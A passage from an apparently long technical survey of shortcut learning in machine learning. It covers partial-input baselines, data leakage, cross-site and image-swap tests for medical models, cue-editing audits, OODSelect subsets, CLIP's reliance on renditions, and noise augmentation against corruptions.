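R(p, q) is the joint contribution of pixel p in one picture and pixel q in the other. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, the largest contributions linked the writing on one image to the writing on the other. BiLRP showed this without needing the images' sources or diagnoses. Comparing error rates by source would also have exposed a problem, but only to someone who knew where each image came from.

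PubMedCLIP had inherited this habit from CLIP, whose training rewards the use of anything that helps match a picture to its caption, including printed words. CLIP's varied training pictures had helped it with sketches but had not prevented this habit. When the researchers added a logo to every picture in a test on types of truck, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. A network trained in the ordinary way on labelled pictures lost only 0.6 points. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, calls such foundation models "a single point of failure".

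Kauffmann and colleagues found a different kind of shortcut in factory inspection. Their detector compares a product's picture, pixel by pixel, with the most similar pictures of sound products and flags large differences. Relevance maps showed that part of its score came from fine, irrelevant detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better way of shrinking the pictures, which smooths out such detail, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* reports that each detector had its own kind of fault and that combining the detectors reduced the problem.

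The explanations also led to repairs. Blurring the pictures before they reached the inspection detector made it perform almost equally well with both shrinking methods. Removing the parts of CLIP that responded most to text brought accuracy on trucks with logos back to 85.0%. Repairing the foundation model helps every classifier that developers later build on it, so they don't have to repeat the repair for each one. But retraining a foundation model is expensive and new versions appear only at intervals, so a model with a known flaw may remain in use for some time.

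## The case for changing the inputs and watching the output

Lapuschkin and colleagues showed that their horse classifier used the copyright tag by cutting the tag out of one photograph and pasting it onto another. Researchers who favour such tests argue that saying a model relies on the tag is a causal claim. It means that the model's answer would change if the tag changed and everything else stayed the same. Neither a high test score nor a heatmap that marks the tag can establish this.

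A full test requires a suspected cue and a way to alter it. Simpler checks require only the dataset, or a second one from elsewhere. They give weaker evidence, but they can show which cues are worth testing fully.

### Hiding part of the input

The easiest check is to train a model on a part of the input that should not be enough to solve the task. If the model does well anyway, the data contain an unintended cue.

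This check became famous in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open. The question can't be answered without the premise, yet in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone and it got 67.0% right on SNLI, a large dataset for this task. Always guessing the most common label would get 34.3%. On MultiNLI, which has more varied texts, the classifier got about 53% right.

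The clues came from how the dataset was made. Crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label, using quick tricks they had developed. For a contradiction, they often wrote "nobody" or "no", or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For an implied sentence, they replaced "dog" with "animal". The example in their instructions used the same trick and may have taught it to them.

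*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports this check on ten datasets, using a model given only the hypothesis. The model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. On one it scored 86.6%, while the best published result for models given both sentences was 80.6%. Hypotheses written by language models also contain clues to the label. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on examples written by GPT-4.

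Models can also answer medical image questions without seeing the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on the questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. They chose a language model released a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have already seen the test questions.

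They also gave finished models questions with the images missing. Across six benchmarks, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, often describing pictures that nobody had supplied. This ratio somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On questions with five options, a model that normally scores 80% would keep a quarter of its accuracy by guessing at random.

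*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter comparison, with 175 New England Journal of Medicine questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, where chance is 20%. When the researchers replaced each question's four wrong options with options from other questions, accuracy fell to 20% without the image and rose to 90.9% with it. Without the image, GPT-5 had apparently relied on clues in the original set of options, or on questions memorized from its training data.

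*RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI scans, passes this check because models score close to chance when they aren't given the images.

A successful partial-input model shows that a cue exists, but a model that sees the whole input may not depend on it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that could be solved from the hypothesis alone and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. The full model used the premise, even against a strong cue in the hypothesis. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and finds that some full models rely on part of the input, depending on task and data.

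A partial-input model's failure also doesn't prove that the data are clean. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng et al., 2019) gives examples in which a hypothesis about a crying child contradicts the premise if the premise mentions a camera, and follows from it otherwise. A model that sees only the hypothesis can't tell which label is correct, but a model that sees both sentences could answer by looking for the word "camera".

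### Tests for leakage

Leakage means that the training data contain information that will be missing when the model is in use. A table for predicting whether a train will be late might include a column for minutes of delay, which the operator fills in only after the train arrives. To catch this, developers check when each value became known and remove any that would not be available at the time of prediction. They can also train a model on each column alone, because a column that predicts the answer almost perfectly by itself may be leaking it.

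Information can also leak between training and test examples. Andrew Ng's research group trained a pneumonia detector using 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients and put a random 80% of the images in the training set. If a patient has four X-rays and one is in the test set, the probability that at least one of the other three is in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The network could therefore raise its score by recognising patients. Developers can prevent this by putting all of a patient's images on the same side of the split and retraining. If accuracy drops, leakage probably inflated the old score. For data with dates, developers should train on earlier cases and test on later ones.

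Such mistakes are common. In a 2023 review, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found that leakage had affected at least 294 publications in 17 disciplines.

Outsiders can test whether a large language model has seen a particular text, even though they can't re-split its data. One method, Min-K%, averages the lowest K percent of the log-probabilities that the model gives to the words, or pieces of words, in the text. Even the least predictable words in a text the model has seen tend to get fairly high probabilities, so a high average suggests that the text was in the training data.

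### Testing at another hospital

A random split cannot reveal that a model relies on an artefact running through the whole dataset, but testing on data from another site can reveal it if those data lack the artefact. The pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals by a metal token comes from *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech and colleagues, 2018). Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because most parts of the image also revealed where it came from. The researchers used X-rays from three sources. According to *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021), in all three comparisons where a detector was trained on a single source, it did better on held-out X-rays from that source than on outside ones.

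A pneumonia detector can perform better than chance just by identifying which hospital an X-ray came from. Suppose half the X-rays come from a hospital where 30% of patients have pneumonia, and half from one where 2% do. A detector that gives every X-ray from the first hospital the same high score, and every other X-ray the same low score, catches 30 of every 32 pneumonia cases (94%) and flags 70 of every 168 healthy patients (42%). Its AUC is (1 + 0.94 − 0.42)/2 = 0.76. At a third hospital, where all X-rays get the same score, its AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

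The score would also be 0.5 within each of the first two hospitals, so scoring each hospital separately would expose this shortcut without any outside data. But Zech and colleagues point out that the same problem can occur within one hospital if its intensive care and outpatient departments use different scanners.

COVID-19 datasets were especially vulnerable because the scans of infected and healthy people often came from different places. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* cites a CT-scan model whose accuracy was 87.7% on one dataset and 56.2% on another.

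Testing a model at another hospital shows how much its performance drops, but not why. The new hospital may simultaneously have sicker patients, different scanners and different rules for labelling images. A good result isn't conclusive either, because the model may rely on an artefact, such as heart-monitor leads, that appears in images from both hospitals.

### Swapping the image

Researchers can test whether a model uses an image by keeping the question fixed and swapping the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight open systems and 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The study replaced each X-ray with one from another patient for whom the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. A system that reads X-rays well should keep its correct answers when the new X-ray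 has the same answer and change them when it has the opposite one.

| System | Accuracy on all questions | Correct answers changed, same finding | Correct answers changed, opposite finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
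| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

The text-only model beat two systems that received images. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral changed some answers, but about equally often whether or not the finding had changed, so its answers did not follow the finding. The top three systems used the image, but when the new X-ray made their correct answers wrong, they kept about half of those answers.

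Swapping images gives better evidence than removing them, because a missing image can change how a system behaves. With no image, Gemma declined to answer any question about whether a finding was present. When the researchers showed the same picture of random noise each time, the three multimodal systems that used images said "no" whenever they answered such a question. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when told the image was missing and asked to guess than when the prompt implied there was an image.

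Swaps still need careful interpretation. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and they concluded that it relied on learned links between images and answers. But a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers and got very few of the new questions right, so the result also suggests that the image determined GPT-5's answer in about half the cases. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read.

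### Editing one cue at a time

Swapping a whole image changes many features at once, so researchers have to change one feature at a time to find out which one matters. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this for text classifiers. It tests BERT and RoBERTa, a similar language model with stronger pretraining, after training both on MultiNLI.

The researchers first gave GPT-4o examples without their labels and prompted it to propose superficial patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as "the hypothesis contains *never*, *no* or *not*". From 625 proposals, they kept ten that had a reliable statistical link with a label and did not duplicate each other. The negation pattern, for example, is associated with the label "contradiction".

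Next, a screen looks at real examples where the cue is present but its usual label is wrong. If the model relies on the cue, it should still predict that label unusually often. The screen compares this rate, p₁, with the rate in examples without the cue, p₂:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, and p is the rate in both groups combined. Suppose the model predicts "contradiction" for 40 of 200 examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions, and for 20 of 200 controls. Then p₁ = 0.2, p₂ = 0.1 and p = 0.15, so z = 0.1/0.0357, or about 2.8. If the cue made no difference, a value this high would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time, which is below the researchers' 1% threshold, so the cue passes.

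Texts with negations may differ from other texts in other ways, so passing is not proof. The last step is to edit the texts. GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the cue but keep the correct label, the code checks that the cue is gone, and another language model checks the label. In one example, the premise describes pagoda-style temples in Nepal, and the hypothesis denies that temples there may take this form "because no one knows this construction style". The edited hypothesis states that temples "cannot use the pagoda form" because the style "is unknown". It still contradicts the premise but contains none of the listed negation words.

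The researchers count a cue as used if removing it lowers the probability the model gives the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01. All ten cues passed the screen for both models, but the edits confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Without the edits, the researchers would have concluded that RoBERTa used all ten cues, including the four that the edits did not confirm.

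The cue with the strongest statistical link failed the test for both models. It pairs a word such as "always" in the premise with one such as "never" in the hypothesis, and it makes the odds of "contradiction" ten times as high. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the models do not use it, but the evidence is thin because they had only 27 edited examples. The average drop was 7.4 points, almost the same as the 7.9 points for ordinary negation, which they confirmed with 421 examples, so the test may have been too small.

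They also tried the method on film reviews, where it should find no shortcuts, because words like "awful" express the sentiment the model is meant to detect. BERT's predictions changed by less than one point on average when the edits removed such words but kept the sentiment. The method tested 13 cues and correctly confirmed none of them as shortcuts.

### Comparing sensitivity across environments

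Some models use columns of numbers, such as age or blood pressure, from several hospitals. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose a test for such models that needs neither retraining nor a list of suspected cues. One hospital serves as the reference. For each feature j and each other hospital e, the test replaces the feature's values with random values from the reference hospital and measures the average size of the change in the model's output, Sⱼ(e). The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio is then

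NSRⱼ = variance of Sⱼ(e) across hospitals / (mean of Sⱼ(e))²

Suppose replacing blood pressure changes a risk score by 2 points at each of two hospitals. The variance is zero, so the ratio of the variance to the squared mean is also zero. If replacing a scanner-dependent measurement changes the score by 1 point at one hospital and 3 at the other, the mean is 2, the variance is 1 and the ratio is 0.25. The method treats blood pressure as causal and the scanner-dependent measurement as spurious.

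This test works if the hospitals differ in their spurious features while the causal features have the same distribution everywhere. It needs at least three hospitals, including the reference, because two give only one comparison, which has no variance. The shifts must also differ in size. If one scanner reads 1 unit higher than the reference and another reads 1 unit lower, both replacements have the same average effect and the ratio doesn't reveal the problem.

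The method misclassifies a causal feature if that feature's distribution changes between environments. Age affects the risk of many diseases, but if one hospital has much older patients, the ratio for age will be above zero and age will look spurious. This is ordinary covariate shift, so requiring causal features to have the same distribution in every environment rules out many real comparisons between hospitals.

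In a linear model, the feature's weight multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation of Sⱼ(e), so it cancels out of their ratio. Vlontzos and colleagues see this as a strength, because the ratio can detect a spurious feature with a small weight. But the ratio therefore shows only whether the feature's distribution shifts. To measure how much the model relies on the feature, developers need the sensitivities themselves.

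The test separated causal from non-causal features perfectly in simulations with at least five environments and large enough shifts. The evidence from real data is much weaker. On bike rental data divided into five environments by month, an average of 75% of the seven features the test ranked as most causal were in fact causal. A random ranking would have averaged 67%, because eight of the twelve features were causal. Temperature, one of those eight, violated the method's condition because its average shifted by 6 to 9 °C between environments.

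### Unnamed cues and unnatural inputs

Edits can test only cues that someone has thought of. UNMASK uses a language model to propose cues, but it can't find one that can't be expressed in a line of code, such as a topic or a writing style. Swapping images removes the need to name a cue, but it doesn't identify which cue the model relies on.

It is also hard to change only one cue at a time. The edit to the Nepal example removed four of the ten cues at once, so if the model's answer changed, we could not tell which of them mattered. The cleanest edits change a cue without changing what the model has to judge. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests language models that look for the error in a record of an AI agent's work. It moves a cue within the record and leaves the error where it was. Researchers who study agents can likewise move an object in a game and leave the goal as it is.

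An edited input may also be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the answer may change because the input is unusual rather than because the cue is missing. In the bike data, replacing the temperature but not the "feels like" temperature can produce days that could never occur. Lotfinia and colleagues measured this side effect with a control. When they blacked out the part of an X-ray that radiologists had marked as showing the finding, MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 33.5% of its correct answers. When they blacked out an area of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position, it still changed 15.3%. Without this control, the model would have seemed about twice as dependent on the marked area.

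## Does accuracy in training conditions predict accuracy elsewhere?

A hospital choosing among several X-ray models may know little about them besides their ordinary test scores. If the straight line that Miller and colleagues found holds for those models, the one with the highest score will probably also do best on the hospital's own patients. The line also suggests that harmful shortcuts are rare. In most of the comparisons, the most accurate models also did better on changed data, whereas they should have done worse if they had gained accuracy by using features that fail elsewhere.

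Critics reply that the line depends on which models researchers compare, which cases they average over and which changes in the data they test.

### Which models enter the comparison

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for cases where higher accuracy in training conditions goes with lower accuracy elsewhere. They used Camelyon17, the tissue images on which Miller and colleagues had found no clear linear relationship between the two. They trained ten copies of one network, each with a different random seed. For each copy, they then retrained only the last layer, with ten more seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Among classifiers built on the same copy, those with higher accuracy on images from the training hospitals nearly always had lower accuracy on images from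 the new hospital, although the differences at the training hospitals were small.

The trend disappeared when the researchers put all ten copies on one plot and kept only the classifiers with ten passes. They suspect earlier studies missed such trends by doing the same. They also found falling trends, to different extents, on four of five other datasets, including the one with birds on land and water backgrounds.

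Some studies test only the models with the highest accuracy in training conditions on changed data. They therefore can't find a model that is slightly less accurate in training conditions but more accurate elsewhere. This matters in practice because developers usually choose among good models, and a trend fitted across very poor to very good models may not help much in predicting how the best ones rank on changed data.

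### How an average can hide a loss

Suppose model B scores higher than model A on the ordinary test, and a developer then tries both on new data:

| New cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of cases | 70% | 85% |
| The other 25% | 60% | 40% |
| All cases | 67.5% | 73.75% |

B is more accurate on both the ordinary test and the new data as a whole, so the two models fit a rising line. But B's accuracy is 20 points lower on a quarter of the new cases, which the overall figures don't show. If there are only two possible answers, B does worse than a coin toss on those cases.

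### OODSelect

In real data, nobody knows in advance which cases make up the losing quarter. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a search method called OODSelect to find them. They train hundreds or thousands of models on the same data and measure each model's ordinary accuracy. Then they run every model on every new case and record whether it was right. Each new case j gets a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1, and the search adjusts the weights to minimise

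corr(a, b(s)) + λ(S − Σsⱼ)²

The vector a lists the models' ordinary accuracies, and b(s) lists their accuracies on the weighted new cases, both on the probit scale. The correlation is 1 if the models lie exactly on a rising line and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one. S is the number of cases the subset should contain, and λ sets the penalty for departing from that number.

A search over so many cases could find a subset that only fits the quirks of particular models. The researchers therefore used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings and the remaining 20% to measure the correlation they report.

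Their most striking result comes from chest X-rays. They trained 1,800 models on four collections to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from another institution. The correlation was 0.86 on the full set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. A table in the paper's appendix gives a weaker −0.46 for a subset of that size. The same table covers the other datasets, and the rows below show the largest subset for each with a correlation of −0.3 or lower:

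| New data | Correlation, all cases | Size of subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS (everyday photographs) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
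| Wildlife cameras | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches, after training on other styles) | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it. This correlation is positive for PACS and one of the tissue hospitals, so the falling trend there depends on how the researchers measure it. The evidence for a falling trend is much stronger in the X-rays and the comments.

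*Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) had already introduced one such subset, CIFAR-10-Neg, on which image classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. The newer study adds evidence that such subsets can make up a large part of a standard test set.

### Does the search create the effect?

A method that looks for falling trends will tend to find some. Salaudeen and colleagues respond that the trend also appeared in models not used in the search. For the X-rays, it persisted when the search and the final test used different families of networks, though its strength changed. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full set. Separate searches for subsets of different sizes also picked many of the same cases, more than chance would explain. The search doesn't always succeed, as the small PACS subset shows.

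These checks make it unlikely that the X-ray result is a statistical accident, but they don't show that a shortcut caused it. Wrong labels could also produce a falling trend, because in a yes-or-no task a model that reads a mislabelled X-ray correctly is marked wrong. To separate shortcuts from label noise and general difficulty, the researchers examined the X-rays that models most often got wrong. The correlation was around zero on small subsets of these and +0.84 on the 55,000 hardest. This rules out difficulty as the only cause, but label errors could still contribute, because a mislabelled X-ray won't be among the most misclassified if weak models often match its wrong label by guessing.

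In the subset, 39% of the X-rays showed no abnormality, compared with 38% in the full set. The subset therefore isn't just a collection of healthy patients, on whom better models might do worse simply because they call more X-rays abnormal. It did differ from the full set in patients' sex and race, and in how many had certain conditions of the lining of the lungs or medical devices visible on the X-ray. These differences could help doctors look for the feature that misled the models, but they don't identify it. For the photograph datasets, the researchers asked AI models to describe how the subsets differed, and the descriptions were unreliable.

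The size of a subset is also easy to misread. In Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best average model could be the worst one for 6–75% of the new data. The correlations don't imply that the model is worst on every case in such a subset. In the invented example, accuracy falls by 20 points on 25% of the cases and rises by 15 points on the others. If a search combined that 25% with another 30% of the cases, accuracy on the combined 55% would still fall, by about 0.9 points. More than half the data would then show a falling trend, although the better model did worse on only a quarter. A correlation also doesn't show how many points of accuracy the better models lose.

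The researchers held back some models for the final test, but they didn't hold back any X-rays. A hospital therefore can't use their result to identify which of its future patients would belong to the subset.

### CLIP without drawings

Comparing models trained on different data gives another reason to doubt the ordinary score. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested how well CLIP handles drawings, paintings and clip art ("renditions") when its training data contain almost none. They labelled 19,000 random web pictures by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions. They then ran the classifiers on about 200 million web pictures and kept only those that could be sorted with 98% precision, which left 57 million natural images, mostly photographs, and 16 million renditions. They cleaned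 the test sets in the same way, because some rendition tests contained photographs.

They then trained new CLIP models on equal numbers of pictures:

| 57 million training pictures | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

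Of the three models, the one trained only on natural images was the most accurate on natural images, but its accuracy on renditions was less than half that of the other two. Someone who chose a model by its accuracy on natural images would therefore have picked the worst one for renditions.

The problem remained when Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 to 57 million pictures. At every size, the model trained on natural images was about 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition tests as the model trained on random web pictures. The natural-image model kept CLIP's effective robustness on new kinds of photographs but lost much of it on renditions, where the researchers judged its performance similar to that of models trained on ImageNet.

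Models trained on a small number of renditions alone were more accurate on rendition tests than models trained on a much larger number of natural images. But models trained on more natural images needed fewer added renditions to reach the same accuracy on drawings. So CLIP transfers some of what it learns from photographs to renditions, but much less than its original scores suggested.

This is compatible with the earlier pruning experiment, in which CLIP lost only about 5 points on sketches after researchers removed the closest matches to the test pictures, because the pruning left many renditions in the training set. Based on the new classifiers, at least 7.9% of the original web pictures were renditions, and at least 6.4% of the pruned set still were, which is more than 11 million pictures. Together, the two experiments indicate that CLIP needs many examples of the test pictures' style,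 but not near-copies of the pictures themselves.

### Whether the usual benchmarks test for shortcuts

If a shortcut still works when the data changes from training to test, models won't score lower for using it. In the cow and camel example, the background rule is still more accurate than the shape rule on new data where the background matches the animal in 93% of pictures.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) use this to criticize the field's standard tests. They derive the conditions under which a change in the data reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that the rising line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, shows that one condition is that the spurious correlation must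 reverse or become much weaker in the new data. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show the rising line. This could explain why, on these datasets, ordinary training often matches or beats methods designed to remove shortcuts, since removing shortcuts doesn't improve a model's score.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports a recommendation that researchers prefer benchmarks without a strong linear relationship between accuracy in training conditions and accuracy elsewhere. That is sensible for testing methods of removing shortcuts, but lacking this relationship isn't enough to make a benchmark good. The relationship also became much looser when Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel, even though no shortcut had reversed. A benchmark's makers still need to show which correlation changed.

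The criticism also doesn't settle how often shortcuts do harm in practice. Defenders of the line can reply that many of the benchmarks contain natural changes, such as a new camera location or a later year, and that a rising line on them is evidence that reversals are uncommon. But relying on a correlation can harm some people even when the correlation holds across many real datasets. If a recommendation system links occupations with gender, and the new data contain the same link, its average score will stay high while it serves people badly if their occupation is unusual for their gender.

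### Evidence for a particular use

To find out whether the model with the best average accuracy is right for its patients, a hospital needs to test each candidate model on labelled cases from its own wards and measure accuracy separately for each group that might matter. General results aren't enough to establish this. Stanford HAI describes a model that learned to detect a collapsed lung partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Such a model could do well on average at any hospital where most of the affected patients already have tubes when they are X-rayed. The hospital should therefore check accuracy separately for patients without tubes, because they still need a diagnosis.

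The number of cases needed depends on the size of the difference in accuracy. If model A is right for 60% of patients in a group and model B for 40%, then with 100 cases the 20-point difference is about three times its standard error of 7 points. If B is right for 55%, it takes about 800 cases for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Testing both models on the same patients usually reduces these numbers, because the models tend to get the same cases wrong.

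The candidates should include some models with slightly lower ordinary scores and versions saved earlier in training. Otherwise the hospital repeats the selection problem Teney and colleagues described. OODSelect could suggest groups nobody had thought of, but the researchers trained at least 710 models for each dataset, which few hospitals could do.

A model's accuracy on new data is hard to estimate without labels. Some methods try, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current ones fail when groups differ by a strong spurious correlation. A hospital would most need them in that situation. On groups without such a correlation, such as the separate object categories in PACS, the methods ranked models reasonably well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

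Choosing a model by its average does no harm if that model is clearly best in every group that matters. If the ranking of the models reverses in one group, the hospital has to decide how much errors in that group count, and may prefer a model with a lower average. To find out whether a shortcut caused the reversal, the hospital would still have to change the suspected cue, for example by editing the tube out of some X-rays, and see whether the model's answers change.

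## Does practice on artificial noise prepare a model for real noise?

A hospital may want an X-ray model to stay accurate when a worn scanner produces grainy images. Collecting and labelling enough grainy X-rays is slow, so developers often add random noise to clean images during training. Some researchers expect this to make a model less sensitive to disturbances in general. Valada and Burgard (2017), in *Deep Spatiotemporal Models for Robust Proprioceptive Terrain Classification*, trained a robot to recognise the ground under its wheels by sound. No training set could contain every real disturbance, so they mixed in recorded background noise at various volumes, and they report that this made the model more robust in real conditions. Other researchers expect a model to handle only the kinds of noise it was trained on.

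### What added noise does to a linear model

Let w·x be the prediction of a linear model with weights w and inputs x. Suppose training adds noise ε to the inputs, and ε averages zero whatever the values of x and the correct answer y. The average squared error is then

E[(y − w·(x + ε))²] = E[(y − w·x)²] + E[(w·ε)²]

because the cross term in the expanded square averages zero. If every input has independent noise of variance s², the last term is s²(w₁² + w₂² + …), or s² times the squared length of the weight vector. Training on noisy inputs therefore amounts to training on clean inputs with a penalty on large weights, a method called ridge regression. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) describes this as a well-known result that is exact for linear regression. For non-linear models, *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) derives an approximate penalty, which grows with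 the noise variance and with how sharply the loss curves around each training example.

The penalty applies equally to all weights only because the added noise is independent and equally strong in every input, so it does not necessarily protect against other kinds of noise. In general the penalty is wᵀΣw, where Σ is the noise's covariance matrix, which records how strong the noise is in each input and how much the noise in different inputs varies together.

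Suppose two thermometers measure the temperature of the same room, and both are exactly right in the training data. Any two weights that add up to 1 then predict the temperature perfectly. The table shows how much squared error noise of variance 1 would add:

| Weights | Separate noise in each | Same noise in both | Noise in the first only | Noise in the second only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
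| ½ and ½ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When each thermometer has separate noise, training leads to equal weights, because the two errors partly cancel. (It also shrinks both weights, but very little if the temperature varies much more than the noise.) Equal weights don't reduce the error when sunlight shifts both readings by the same amount. If training adds noise only to the first thermometer, the best weights are 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Noise in the first thermometer then has no effect, but noise in the second adds four times as much squared error as it would with equal weights.

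### Networks trained on one distortion

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found an extreme case of this in image networks. They trained a separate network on each of several distortions, using pictures in 16 classes, where chance is 6.25%. Each network did better than people on its own distortion. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount, to people. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa.

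Training on more kinds of distortion hardly helped. Networks trained on eight distortions at once, with one of the two kinds of noise left out, had 11–14% accuracy on the missing kind, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it. Human observers handled most of the distortions well without such training, so general robustness is possible in principle.

### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced the standard test for this problem. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet test pictures with 15 kinds of simulated damage, each at five strengths. The damage includes pixel noise, blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital defects such as heavy compression. For each kind, a model's corruption error is

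(sum of its error rates at the five strengths) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

where AlexNet is an older network that serves as a yardstick. The final score is the average over the 15 kinds. ResNet-50 had 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean pictures (23.9% against 43.5%), but its score on ImageNet-C was only 23% better. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the benchmark's own corruptions, since the aim was to measure how models handle new ones.

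Rusak, Schott and colleagues used this benchmark to defend noise training in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020). They further trained a ResNet-50 that had already learned ImageNet, adding independent Gaussian noise to half of the pictures. Its accuracy on corruptions other than noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while its accuracy on clean pictures barely changed. The results depended heavily on the strength of the noise, and they point out that Geirhos and colleagues had used much stronger noise. But the two studies also differed in other ways, including the starting network and the share of clean pictures, so comparing them doesn't establish whether noise strength explains their different results.

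Rusak and colleagues also trained a second network to generate the noise that most confused the classifier. When they let this noise be correlated between neighbouring pixels, the classifier did better on simulated snow, which the noise resembled, but its average accuracy on the non-noise corruptions did not improve (47.0%, against 47.7% when the noise was independent between pixels). This fits the covariance penalty, in which the structure of the noise determines what the model learns to ignore.

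### Similarity between practice and test

Altered training images can resemble a test corruption without including it. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on pictures overlaid with shifted or rotated copies of themselves. These networks did much better on motion blur because the overlaid copies look blurred. Training on colour changes did not help with motion blur.

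Mintun and colleagues measured this resemblance by recording how each distortion shifted the activations in a network's last hidden layer, averaged over many pictures. They then calculated the distance from a test corruption to the most similar of 100,000 distortions sampled from a training method. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error of the trained networks.

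They also built a new set of corruptions that was as hard as ImageNet-C for ordinary networks but did not resemble it:

| Training on ImageNet | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix (mixtures of common picture edits) | 49.2% | 52.4% |

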